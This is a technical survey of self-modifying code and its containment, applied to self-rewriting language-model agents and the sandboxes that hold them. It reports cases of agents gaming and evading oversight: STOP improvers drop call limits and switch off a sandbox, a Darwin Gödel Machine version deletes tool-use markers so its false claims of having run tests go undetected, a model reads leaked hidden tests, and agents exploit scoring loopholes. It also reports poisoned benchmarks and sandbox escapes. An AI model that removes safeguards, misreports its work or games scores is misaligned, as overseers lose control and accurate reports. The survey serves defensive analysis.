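### Turning a changing program into a fixed one

Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, asked whether self-modifying programs can follow patterns of steps that fixed ones can't. He worked with program schemata, flowcharts that give the order of operations and tests but not what they compute. In his self-modifying version, an instruction can replace the operation in another instruction or change where a jump leads. A very small program of this kind might be:

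1. Print "first".
2. Change instruction 1 to: print "again".
3. Go to instruction 1.

It prints "first" once and then "again" forever. Instruction 1 has only two versions, so a fixed program can include both:

1. Print "first".
2. Print "again".
3. Go to instruction 2.

Reiter's method does this for any such program. He defines the program's state at any moment as the current version of every changeable instruction and the current target of every changeable jump. He then makes a separate copy of each instruction for every state in which the program can reach it. Each copy has one fixed operation, so he can delete the instructions that rewrite the program. The resulting flowchart performs the same operations and tests in the same order.

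The fixed version may be much longer. Ten instructions with two versions each have 1,024 combinations, and the method may need that many copies of every instruction. But people can answer any question about the self-modifying flowcharts that they can answer about the fixed ones, including whether a program halts. Turing's proof doesn't apply, because a schema leaves open what its tests compute, so the question is only about paths through the flowchart.

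The method fails if a program can grow without limit. Reiter gives an example with one test and one operation, A. Each time the test returns yes, the program adds another copy of A to a chain of instructions. When the test returns no, the program runs the chain and halts. The number of times A runs is always one more than the number of yeses. A fixed flowchart can't do this because its only memory is its current position, and it has a limited number of positions.

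The growing program uses its own length as a counter. An ordinary fixed program could do the same task by keeping the count in a memory cell. Growth gives the program more memory but no new operation, because the chain contains only A however long it becomes. Reiter assumes that "no form of self-modification can enlarge the class of computable functions" and expects the benefit to be in how programs organise their steps.

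### A program that edits its own addresses

Self-modification matters more in a language without indirect addressing. Indirect addressing lets an instruction look up a cell's number in memory; without it, an instruction can use only the cell numbers written into it. In *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages*, Elgot and Robinson (1964) studied "finitely determined" instructions, each of which, roughly, depends on and affects a fixed, finite set of cells. They proved that programs made of such instructions can do more if they can change the addresses in their own instructions.

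Subleq, the one-instruction language, shows how this works. Suppose cells 100 to 102 hold 5, 7 and 9, and a program has to subtract all three from the 30 in cell 20. Cells 21 to 24 hold −1, 1, 3 and 0. The program occupies cells 0 to 11:

| Cells | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | `100, 20, 3` | Subtract the number in cell 100 from cell 20 |
| 3–5 | `21, 0, 6` | Subtract −1 from cell 0, which adds 1 to it |
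| 6–8 | `22, 23, -1` | Subtract 1 from the count in cell 23, and halt if it reaches 0 |
| 9–11 | `24, 24, 0` | Go back to cell 0 |

Cell 0 is the address field of the first instruction, so that instruction is different on each pass:

| Pass | First instruction | Cell 20 | New value of cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `100, 20, 3` | 30 − 5 = 25 | 101 |
| 2 | `101, 20, 3` | 25 − 7 = 18 | 102 |
| 3 | `102, 20, 3` | 18 − 9 = 9 | 103 |

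If cell 23 held 1,000 instead of 3, the same twelve cells of code would process a thousand numbers. If the program couldn't write to cell 0, it would need a separate instruction for each number, so no program of fixed length could handle lists of every length.

Rojas's *Conditional Branching is not Necessary for Universal Computation in von Neumann Computers* describes a machine with four instructions: load a number, store a number, add 1, and jump. None of them jumps only under some condition, so the program builds the jump it needs. In Rojas's encoding, the number 1 is also the instruction "jump forward one cell", and 2 is "jump forward two cells". To act on a bit, the program adds 1 to it and stores the result as its next instruction. A 0 therefore leads to the next cell and a 1 to the cell after that, and those two cells contain jumps to different parts of the program. A loop that copies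 code ends when it copies a new jump over its own first instruction.

If programs can write to their own code, they may therefore regain indirect addressing or conditional jumps that operators removed from the permitted list, which is a gain in computing power. But Rojas leaves out input and output instructions, so his programs could not send out any data, however many times they rewrote themselves.

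### Running a changed copy as data

Suppose the operators forbid all changes to code during a run. A program can still store a changed copy of itself as data and interpret it. For subleq, a fixed program could hold all the memory cells in a table and repeat these steps, starting with p = 0:

1. Read a, b and c from entries p, p + 1 and p + 2.
2. Subtract entry a from entry b.
3. If entry b is now zero or less, set p to c. Otherwise, add 3 to p.
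4. Stop if p is negative. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The interpreter's steps never change. When the subleq program adds 1 to its own address field, the interpreter only changes entry 0 of a table from 100 to 101. On the next pass, it reads 101 and subtracts the next number in the list.

Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, turned this idea into a theorem. They compared a machine that has a fixed program and indirect addressing with one that stores its program in memory and has no indirect addressing. On the second machine, programs "must modify themselves in order to access an unbounded number of registers". Cook and Reckhow wrote a fixed program for the first machine that interprets any program for the second, including self-modifying ones, and takes at most a constant multiple of the original time. The second machine can imitate each instruction of the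 first with at most six of its own. Self-modification can also be removed directly. According to *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, which deals with malware that uses self-modification to conceal itself, a general procedure can rewrite self-modifying programs as ones that don't modify themselves.

A ban on self-modifying code therefore does not limit what a program can compute if the language is Turing complete. Turner's language, in which every program halts, can't express its own interpreter, so this argument applies to it only if the number of steps is limited.

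The interpreted copy gains no new effects on the outside world. Suppose the outer program can do arithmetic and output text, and the copy contains a new instruction, "delete file 7". The outer program has to carry out that instruction with its own operations, and none of them deletes a file. It could cross file 7 off a list in its memory, but the real file would still be on the disk. Every step of the copy is a sequence of steps from the permitted list, and premise 2 covers all such sequences.

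The copy also runs more slowly, which matters if there is a time limit. If the interpreter takes 20 steps to run each of the copy's steps, a limit of 10,000 steps leaves the copy 500. If that copy interprets another copy at the same rate, the second copy gets 25 steps.

But a copy can get around a safeguard inside the program itself. Suppose a purchasing program contains a fixed routine that sends any order over £1,000 to a manager for approval. A modified copy could leave out that routine, and if the outer program forwards the copy's orders, no manager will see them, even though the original routine is unchanged. If the check is part of the host's "place an order" operation, it applies to every order, whichever code produced it.

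### What separating code from data is good for

Whether to forbid self-modification depends on what a program could write into its own code. In BFF, a variant of Brainfuck whose programs rewrite themselves, any byte that isn't an instruction does nothing. A BFF program can therefore overwrite itself with any bytes and still contain no forbidden operation, so banning self-modification would not make it any better contained.

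A program running directly on an x86 processor, however, can sometimes make a system call even after a checker has confirmed that its code contains no instruction for one. On 64-bit x86 processors, that instruction consists of the two bytes 15 and 5. The program can use permitted instructions to store those bytes in memory and then jump to them. If the processor allows that memory to be executed, the program makes the system call. An interpreted copy couldn't do this, because the interpreter would treat 15 and 5 only as entries in its table.

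Separating code from data prevents a program from rewriting itself as it runs. Processors divide memory into pages, and the operating system can mark each page as writable, executable or both. If no page is ever both, a program can't write new instructions and then run them. Compilers normally make code pages read-only, so *Self Modify*, part of the manual for the program-disguising tool Tigress, tells users to compile its self-modifying output with writable code pages. A program can ask the operating system to change a page's markings while it runs, so operators have to restrict that system call too.

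A tool can also use page markings to detect changes to code without forbidding them. *Instrumenting self-modifying code* describes one that adds monitoring instructions to a running program. It marks the pages it has processed as read-only, so any attempt to change them interrupts the program, and the tool can then process the new code.

Fixed code is also easier to analyse. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* shows that treating an instruction that rewrites code as an ordinary copy gives the wrong set of possible paths through the program. The paper instead models a program as having rules that can change during the run, and its tool analysed several pieces of self-modifying malware. The advantage of fixed code is limited, because an interpreter may have only a few fixed lines while its behaviour depends almost entirely on the program it reads as data.

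A ban on changing code in place achieves little if the permitted operations include loading new code. The language Erlang never changes a module once it is loaded, but a running system can replace the module with a new version, and programmers use this to install urgent fixes without stopping the system. According to *Erlang Binary and Source Code Obfuscation* (2026), a single function could repeatedly edit its own source code, reload it and call itself. The new version could use any operation that Erlang allows, so the operators would have to restrict the loading operation or check what it loads.

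*Reflection and Hyper-Programming in Persistent Programming Systems* (2010) lists three ways for a program to change itself. The program can alter the data structure that an interpreter reads, alter its own compiled code, or generate new code and run that. All the systems the paper describes use the third way, which makes new code easier to check before it runs. Some check that each operation receives the right kind of data, while others run whatever the program generates. Native Client, Google's former browser sandbox, later allowed new code too if it passed the same checks as the original.

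### Changes under rules

Most methods for proving statements about programs assume that the code doesn't change while it runs. In 2007, Cai, Shao and Vaynberg dropped this assumption and treated code as ordinary data in memory, so a proof can include statements about the instructions as well as the numbers they work on.

For the subleq program, a suitable statement is that after k passes, cell 0 holds 100 + k, cell 20 holds 30 minus the first k numbers in the list, and cell 23 holds 3 − k. This is true at the start, when k is 0, and each pass keeps it true. The program halts after three passes, so cell 20 ends up holding 9. The proof also shows that the changing instruction takes its numbers only from cells 100, 101 and 102, although the instruction itself doesn't set that limit.

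A proof in this system can cover one piece of code at a time and mention only the memory that code uses. The proof remains valid when other code runs alongside, as long as the other code does not touch that memory. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that their method never proves anything false. They tested it on examples that run on ordinary x86 processors or a simulator.

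This guarantees what the proof states, but only for that program, so each new program needs its own proof. Automation helps prove some properties. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser that tries to prove memory safety, which roughly means that a program uses only the memory it should. Its developers proved the analyser correct in Coq and ran it on several of the 2007 examples.

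Another way to avoid separate proofs is to verify the software that generates the code. Researchers have done this for a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into x86 instructions while the program runs. Their proof had to account for the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory that may still hold the old version of an instruction after the program has changed it.

Proofs about code that changes only part of an instruction, as the subleq program does, are still at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026), a student research project, extends an existing proof tool to real machine code of this kind. It verifies a toy example in detail and sketches a proof for a hot patcher, a program that updates other software without stopping it.

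The prototype in Christen's *Curb your self-modifying code* (2022) allows changes only in specified regions of the code and allows only specified transitions between code and data. He describes the problem as balancing the program's freedom to find solutions against the need to prevent security problems and invalid code. The design follows his "allagmatic method", a framework for modelling complex systems that draws on the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Alfred North Whitehead. He compares the prototype's controls to the way cells regulate their genes. One of his interests is open-ended evolution, in which a simulated system keeps producing new forms, and he studies it in *System Metamodeling of Open-Ended Evolution Implemented with Self-Modifying Code*.

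The prototype shows that such controls are possible, but Christen doesn't claim to prove what the changed code will do. Limiting changes to certain regions protects the code outside them from being overwritten but, as with AlphaEvolve's marked blocks, doesn't limit what the new code can do. Limiting the transitions is more useful for restricting the new code, because if data can become code at only one point, the operators can put a check there and refuse any operation that isn't on the permitted list. The check and the list must be outside every region the program may change.

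## Language-model systems that rewrite their own code between runs

Premise 3 is that neither a machine-written program nor the system that writes it can change the permitted list or its enforcement. Whether this holds for a language-model system that rewrites its own source files depends on which files the system can write to and which settings its new code can change.

Programs that improve themselves are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could modify and test. According to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to remove unproductive rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change will improve its expected results.

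Current systems use tests instead of proofs. A typical round has four steps:

1. The system selects a version of its own code, and a language model proposes an edit.
2. The edited version attempts a fixed set of test tasks, called a benchmark.
3. A scoring program measures how well it did.
4. The system keeps or discards the edited version, then starts the next round from a version it has kept.

A benchmark score doesn't measure everything an edit changes. If an edit removes a safety check, the score may stay the same, or it may go up if the check was slowing the program down.

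### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An early experiment with this loop comes from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They began with a short Python program called an improver. It takes another program, asks a language model for better versions, scores them and returns the best one. Since the improver is a program too, it can also improve itself. If I₀ is the original improver, L the language model and û the score for improvers, the first two rounds are:

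- I₁ = I₀(û, I₀, L)
- I₂ = I₁(û, I₁, L)

To calculate û, the system runs an improver on a set of ordinary programming tasks and averages the scores of the programs it returns.

In the main task, a program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise, but a few of the labels are wrong. The program must predict the correct labels for new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average scores on new instances rose over the first few rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they fell. One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five other tasks. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one of them, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another.

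The language model itself never changed, but it could rewrite any part of the improver, which made it hard to limit how often the improver called the model and the scoring function. Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits at first. Most early programs obeyed them, but the loop favoured those that did not, because they scored better. When the limits were part of the improver's own text, the model often left them out of the next version for "simplification". The researchers also gave the improver access to the model through an object that enforced the limits, but at least one proposed improver tried to create a new object with higher limits.

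### How often an edit skipped the sandbox

Zelikman and colleagues then measured how often an edit would remove a safeguard. They added a sandbox to the scoring function, with a setting in the improver's code that turned it on. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote 10,000 separate improvements to the original improver, and then 10,000 more from a version with a warning not to change the setting. These are the shares that appeared to skip the sandbox:

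| Model | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference for either model. In comments about removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar, never a malicious purpose. The researchers consider a model's "intent" ill-defined in any case.

The check was a text search for two code fragments, one that turned the sandbox off and one that called a Python function for running text as code. This search misses any other way around the sandbox, and it counts programs that contain one of the fragments but never run it. The percentages are therefore rough estimates for two models from 2023.

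They also apply to a single edit, while a self-rewriting system makes many. If every edit had an independent 0.42% chance of skipping the sandbox, 100 edits would have about a 34% chance of including at least one that did. But the edits aren't independent, because each one builds on an earlier version. If skipping the sandbox made the program faster and the score rewarded speed, the loop would tend to keep that change.

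Premise 3 was false in this experiment because the model was rewriting the file that contained the setting. The host could instead run every program in the sandbox and offer no way to turn the sandbox off. The same edits would then at most cause an error.

The scoring function was also flawed because it divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings without checking the layout of the predictions. Suppose a program returns 30 predictions as a column, while the 30 correct answers are in a row. The Python library may then compare every prediction with every answer, making 900 comparisons. Random guesses would match in about 450 of them, and dividing 450 by 30 gives an accuracy of 1,500%. In the experiment, a similar layout error produced an "accuracy" of over 1,000%, and the loop would have kept such a program as a large improvement.

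### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. It rewrites a coding agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. After the agent attempts a benchmark, a language model reads the records of its work and suggests a change in plain English. The agent then makes that change to its own source code. The system keeps an archive of versions and sometimes builds on a low-scoring version in case that leads to a better one.

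The agent's developers reported that its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages.

They also reported that the system had gamed a measure. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had not run, so they rewarded versions that did this less. To detect false claims, their scoring code checked for markers that the agent's software wrote whenever it used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change the markers. The false claims continued, but the scoring code could no longer detect them. The scoring code was unchanged, but it failed because it relied on records from code that the agent could edit.

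Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and its own instructions. Researchers instructed the original Darwin Gödel Machine to look for general improvements and avoid changes that helped only with particular tasks. In Hyperagents, the meta agent can delete an instruction like this, so a safeguard has to be somewhere that neither agent can edit.

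Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found a leak in how both systems set up Polyglot-style tasks. The agent's container was supposed to have no access to the hidden tests or the model answers, but it included the project's version history, which contained both. In some of their preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them and used them to cheat. It only had to read files in its own container, which it was allowed to do. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix of removing the history. The older models in the published Polyglot experiments may never have noticed the leak.

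*Mendel Gödel Machine*, from August 2026, changes what the agent sees before it edits its own code. Earlier systems usually showed the agent the record of one failed task. This one can also show it two of its attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by another version of the agent. If the other version succeeded, the agent looks for what that version did differently and writes something similar into its own code.

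The experiments compared this with HGM, an earlier method that uses one failure at a time. Each method made 24 edits and ran 200 task evaluations, with the same fixed language model:

| Benchmark | Original agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| 60 tasks from Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

On SWE-bench, the two methods differ by only three tasks out of 60, and the cost of the experiments limited how often they could be repeated. There is stronger evidence that the edits were useful in general. Evolving an agent on Polyglot also raised its score on tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 26.7%, without further edits.

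According to the paper, a harmful edit can persist in later versions of the agent. Comparing versions may also let harmful behavior spread between branches. If one version succeeds by taking an unsafe shortcut, a version from a different branch could learn the shortcut from the record of that success, even though no code passes directly between them.

### What an edit can reach

These systems differ mainly in which parts they can edit:

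| System | Can be edited | Stays fixed | Where the code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver | The language model, the tasks and the scoring function | In the sandbox test, a sandbox that the improver's code could turn off |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's source code, including its tools | The language model and the program that manages the archive | Containers |
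| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The language model and the hidden tests | Containers |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The coding agent's source code | The language model | Containers with no network and read-only access to the host's files |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, stored lessons and the meta agent's procedure | The language model, the scoring programs, the spending limits and the rules for accepting edits | Fresh containers or cloud sandboxes, normally with no network |

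None of these systems restricts the agent to a short list of operations. The agents write ordinary code, mostly in Python, and the container limits what that code can do. The container's settings therefore do much of what the permitted list does in the original argument, and premise 3 requires that the agent can't change those settings.

The systems also need to protect some files from edits. Limiting where new code goes, as AlphaEvolve does with its marked blocks, isn't enough, because an edited tool may overwrite the scoring program when the agent next runs the tool. The scoring program has to be out of the tool's reach then, for example by being kept outside the container.

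### The Infinity Machine's kernel

*Infinity Machine* (October 2026) gives the most detailed account of this division. Its system, which works on research problems whose answers a program can check, has an editable part called the genome and a fixed part called the kernel. By the paper's rule, the genome contains whatever the agent may have a legitimate reason to change, and the kernel contains anything that would let the agent change its own grade if it were editable.

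| Genome | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Instructions for the agents that work on problems | Scoring programs and hidden test data |
| Instructions and procedure for the meta agent that proposes edits | The program that accepts or rejects edits |
| Tools, with tests for each one | The archive of earlier versions, which allows any edit to be undone |
| Reusable skills | Spending limits |
| A "playbook" of lessons from earlier runs | The system's own record of what the agents did |

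An agent works in a new container that holds the genome and the public part of the task, but no hidden data, passwords or kernel files. When the agent finishes, the kernel moves its solution to a separate sandbox and scores it. The kernel also records the agent's tool use itself instead of relying on the agent's account. This avoids the weakness that the Darwin Gödel Machine exploited when it removed its markers.

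The kernel puts each proposed edit to the genome through these checks:

1. The edit may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every kernel file must be identical to the original, byte for byte.
2. The edited version attempts two groups of programming tasks. One group includes finding a short route between points, and the other, kept separate, includes packing items into bins.
3. The kernel rejects the edit if the score for either group falls by more than 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), or if the edited version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.
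4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit has to wait for a person to review it.

The last rule is useful because a sudden large gain may mean that the edit has found a flaw in the scoring.

Only one edit went through the full process in the paper's experiments. It added four lessons that the system had drawn from its earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first group of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the second, but the kernel rejected the edit because the new version cost 2.02 times as much to run. All of the paper's research results therefore came from the original genome, and the paper reports no case in which the kernel evaluated an edit by the meta agent. The design is meant to protect the kernel, but the experiments hardly tested that protection against a system that was actively rewriting itself.

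The agents cannot change the kernel, but the operator repaired faults in it and replaced some of its search strategies by hand during the experiments. He also wrote the system and its scoring programs with help from Claude, the same family of models that the agents use. A language model therefore had some influence on the part of the system that is supposed to restrain it, though Premise 3 still holds if the operator reviews that code properly.

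### When the fixed part is wrong

A scoring program can be flawed even if agents can't alter it. *Infinity Machine* reports four cases of specification gaming, usually within a single round of the search. In one, the task was to build a neural network with as few adjustable numbers as possible that could add two ten-digit numbers. The agents had a network with five adjustable numbers. They hard-coded four of these as constants, which the scoring program didn't count, and claimed a network with one.

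In another case, agents searched measurements of starlight for signs of unknown planets. One worked out that the scoring program did not limit credit for certain kinds of single event, and submitted 240 of them. It had written this plan in its notebook, and the agents in the first case had also pointed out their loophole, so the operator could have found both loopholes by reading the agents' reports.

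The paper reports that two of its scoring programs were exploitable for a full iteration before its author fixed them. It concludes that the main remaining risk is the software around the agents, not the agents themselves. In all four cases the agents only submitted misleading solutions, so none was a failure of containment. The paper reports no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but nobody searched the records systematically for one.

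Scoring errors matter more when the score decides which edits are kept. If the tasks in the kernel's second check had a similar loophole, an edit that led the agent to exploit it could pass and affect every later version.

The system also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses the problem and writes the scoring program. The kernel tests that program on examples with known answers. A second agent then tries to make the program accept invalid solutions, and the kernel repeats each attempt. In three runs, the final scoring programs rejected every attempt.

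One of them nevertheless ranked solutions backwards. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have treated it as worse. The checks had tested whether the program accepted the right solutions, but not whether it gave better ones a higher score. No agent found a solution with 179, so the error did not affect the result.

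Autonomous mode also relaxes the container's limits. The agents that choose the problem and check the scoring program have network access so they can read published research. A connection that can fetch a web page can usually send data too, so operators who prohibit sending data would need to filter the connection.

### Poisoned benchmarks

An attacker may be able to influence a self-rewriting agent without editing its code. Roesner and Kohno gave three such agents a benchmark that they could pass only by writing code that skipped a standard security check. Skipping the check was reasonable for the test tasks but unsafe in general. The researchers wanted to know whether later versions of the agents would write the same insecure code for ordinary tasks.

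Researchers tested Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a 2025 system that can rewrite its own instructions. Each evolved agent solved ten new tasks three times, producing 30 solutions. In all five runs with Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, all 30 solutions were insecure. After evolving on a harmless version of the benchmark, the same systems produced no insecure solutions.

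The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to influence. The attack worked only after the researchers changed the system's instructions to encourage more task-specific tools, and then only with one of the three language models they tried. An attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have made that change. The original instructions had discouraged narrow improvements for reasons unrelated to security.

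This attack concerns premise 4. The agents edited only what they were allowed to, and nothing escaped their containers. The insecure code becomes dangerous when someone runs it on another computer with a network connection and data worth stealing. A fixed kernel would not prevent this if the operator unknowingly put a poisoned benchmark in it.

Further evolution on the harmless benchmark did not remove the problem. A benchmark designed to penalise this flaw reduced the insecure solutions to 8 out of 30 for the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and to none for the other two. The researchers could design that benchmark only because they knew what the flaw was.

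Review by other language models was not reliable either. The Self-Improving Coding Agent has three model-based reviewers for its edits, and they approved the insecure instructions because the instructions raised the benchmark score. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems. It approved the first insecure edit after accepting the argument for it, but objected in the next round, after which the agent's solutions were all safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving such a reviewer a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score.

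## How well interpreters, verifiers and sandboxes have held

Premise 1 requires that a program can run only the operations on the permitted list. This depends on the restriction's trusted part, the code and hardware that must work correctly for it to hold. Engineers have three main ways to enforce a list:

- An interpreter has a routine for each listed operation and for no other.
- A verifier inspects a program before it runs and rejects it if it could do something forbidden.
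- A compiler translates the program into a language that has no dangerous operations.

People have used and attacked systems of all three kinds for years, so there is a public record of how they fail.

### Interpreters for part of Python

To run `total + 5`, an interpreter first turns the text into a tree, with "add" at the top and "total" and "5" below it. It then looks up its routine for "add", fetches the two values and adds them. A Brainfuck interpreter needs only eight routines, and all its values are bytes, so one person can check all of it.

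Python is harder to restrict because its values are objects with links to other objects, and a running program can follow many of those links. A program can therefore still reach the function that opens files after that function's name has been removed.

Python once had a restricted mode, built on the `rexec` module. It ran untrusted code in the ordinary interpreter but replaced dangerous functions with versions that checked each request. Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class, which created new ways for code to escape the restrictions. According to the release notes for Python 2.3, in 2003, nobody had the interest or the time to fix them, so the developers disabled the module. They later left it out of Python 3.

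Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, made another attempt with a project called pysandbox. In 2013, after three years of work, he told the other developers that it was "broken by design". Python's features for examining objects gave programs too many ways out. The sandbox's security also depended on more than 126,000 lines of C in the interpreter's two main source directories, and a fault in any of them might let a program escape. His protections blocked ordinary operations, such as deleting an entry from a dictionary, so the sandbox was of little use beyond simple arithmetic. He concluded that Python should run inside an external sandbox.

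Agents that write Python have revived the idea of limiting code to a fixed set of operations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publishes smolagents, a library for such agents. Its local interpreter goes through a program's syntax tree and carries out one operation at a time. By default it blocks imports of modules that the user has not authorised, and it limits the total number of operations. It raises an error when it reaches an operation that its developers have not defined.

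In its documentation, Hugging Face describes this interpreter as a first layer of security that is safer than ordinary Python, but warns that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. For strong isolation, it recommends running the code in a container or on a remote machine. It also warns that if the user authorises an image library, a program could fill the disk with large images. Premise 2 would then fail, because the program would be using only permitted operations.

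Premise 1 has failed too. In 2025, a public vulnerability notice reported that code could escape the interpreter in version 1.14 and run without restrictions. Hugging Face fixed the fault in version 1.17. The interpreter limits the operations, but it runs inside ordinary Python and handles ordinary Python objects, so it has to block the same unwanted links that Stinner faced. Monty avoids that problem because its developers wrote a new interpreter with its own objects, but it is too recent to have much of a record.

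### Java's Security Manager

Java's designers planned for untrusted code from the start. In the 1990s, web pages could include small Java programs called applets, and Java's Security Manager limited what the applets could do.

When an applet called a library method to open a file, the library called the Security Manager, which checked the chain of methods that had led to the request. It refused the request if any of them came from code without permission. Trusted library code could mark a request as privileged, and the check then stopped at that code without examining the methods that had called it. This let an applet display text in a font, for example, without having permission to read the font file.

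This made the trusted part very large. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, counted more than 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions and a similar number that had to vouch for requests. If a method lacked its check, every applet had access. A method that vouched for requests it should have refused could be misused like Miller's Alice, who writes to the password file for anyone who asks.

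The OpenJDK proposal JEP 411 marked Java's Security Manager for removal in Java 17, in 2021, and JEP 486 permanently disabled it in Java 24, in 2025. By then, browsers no longer ran applets. In the proposals, Java's developers argue that few people used the Security Manager on servers, that its permissions were hard to get right, and that it took a lot of work to maintain. They recommend containers and other sandboxes outside the Java runtime for untrusted code. They abandoned the Security Manager largely because its benefits no longer justified the work it required, not because of one decisive escape.

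### Native Client

Native Client let web pages run x86 machine code in the Chrome browser. Yee, Sehr and colleagues at Google describe it in *Native Client* (2009). Before a program could run, a verifier checked that it contained no forbidden instruction. These included:

- instructions that make system calls
- instructions that change the processor's memory segments, which confined the program to its own area
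- the ordinary instruction for returning from a function, because another part of the program could change the return address after a check but before its use

A verifier for x86 code first has to find all the instructions. They vary in length, and the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. A program that looks harmless when read from its first byte might contain a forbidden instruction that runs only if the program jumps into the middle of another instruction.

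Native Client prevented this by dividing the code into blocks of 32 bytes. The verifier worked as follows:

1. Read the instructions in order from the beginning, record where each one starts, and reject the program if any is forbidden.
2. Reject the program if an instruction crosses from one block into the next.
3. For each jump with a fixed destination, check that the destination is on the record.
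4. For each jump whose destination the program calculates while running, check that the instruction just before it rounds the destination down to the start of a block.

Suppose a program calculates 1,000 as the address to jump to. The rounding instruction changes this to 992, the start of a block (31 × 32). No instruction crosses a block boundary, so one must start at 992, and the verifier has already checked that instruction. The verifier has also checked that no jump can skip the rounding instruction.

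Yee and colleagues prove that this is enough by showing that the processor is always at a recorded instruction. From any such instruction, the program can continue to the next one, make a fixed jump, or make a calculated jump. Steps 1, 3 and 4 cover these cases. The proof assumes that the code does not change, so the operating system made the code pages read-only. It doesn't cover interruptions such as hardware errors, which ended the program.

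A verified program could affect anything outside its sandbox only through a trusted component called the service runtime. The runtime provided memory, threads and messages, but no local file access or direct network connections. A second sandbox filtered the whole process's system calls in case the first one failed.

The verifier had fewer than 600 C statements and checked about 30 megabytes of code per second. The compiler did not have to be trusted, because the verifier would reject any program that broke the rules, even if a faulty or malicious compiler had produced it.

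The verifier was small, but Yee and colleagues report that Google's first tests, which used random instructions and randomly altered programs, exposed "critical implementation defects". Later tests found no more. The tests also showed that certain instructions could make some processors hang until someone switched the machine off and on again. Google then permitted only known, useful forms of the prefix bytes that modify x86 instructions, and the problem did not recur.

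Google also held a public contest in 2009, in which entrants found further bugs. Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist whose research Google had built on, described the system to The Register (2011) as "pretty robust". He and other researchers later built RockSalt, a smaller and faster verifier, and used the proof checker Coq to relate it to a mathematical model of x86.

Such a proof still depends on the hardware. In 2015, Google researchers showed that a physical weakness in some memory chips allowed a program to escape from Native Client, even though its code had passed every check. Google responded by removing one more instruction from the permitted list, which had been correct for ideal hardware.

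In *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* (Chromium Blog, 2017), Google said it was ending the project because the portable version of Native Client was little used and had worked well in Chrome but not across browsers, while several browsers already supported WebAssembly. Google did not cite security as a reason.

### Verifying code that changes while it runs

The original Native Client rules excluded self-modifying code and just-in-time compilers. Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code*, removed this limit without allowing programs to write to their own code. A program instead submits new code to the service runtime, which does the following:

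1. Check that the destination is in the area for code and starts at a block boundary.
2. Copy the new code into private memory, so that the program can't change it after the check.
3. Run the usual verifier on the copy.
4. Reserve the destination, provided that it is unused.
5. Copy the code there. Until the copy is complete, every block begins with a "halt" instruction, which ends the program if it arrives too early.

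Changes to existing code must meet stricter rules. The new instructions must fill the same space as the old ones, with the same boundaries between them, and the program can't add, remove or alter the instructions that act as guards. It can replace one number or one harmless operation with another, but it can't join two short instructions into a long one. Every jump that was valid before the change therefore stays valid.

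Deleting code is difficult because another thread, a part of the program running at the same time, may be paused in the middle of it. The service runtime puts a halt instruction at the start of each block and waits until every thread has called the runtime. No thread is then in the old code, so the space is free for new instructions.

When one processor core rewrote an instruction while another was executing it, the second core sometimes ran a mixture of old and new bytes. Ansel and colleagues observed this on every processor they tested, and had to write instructions in a particular way to prevent it.

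They adapted two large systems to these rules: V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, and Mono, which runs C# programs. This meant changing or adding less than 3% of each system's code. Both systems could then generate machine code constantly without having to be trusted. A verifier can therefore enforce a fixed list of operations even on instructions that did not exist when the program started.

### The eBPF verifier

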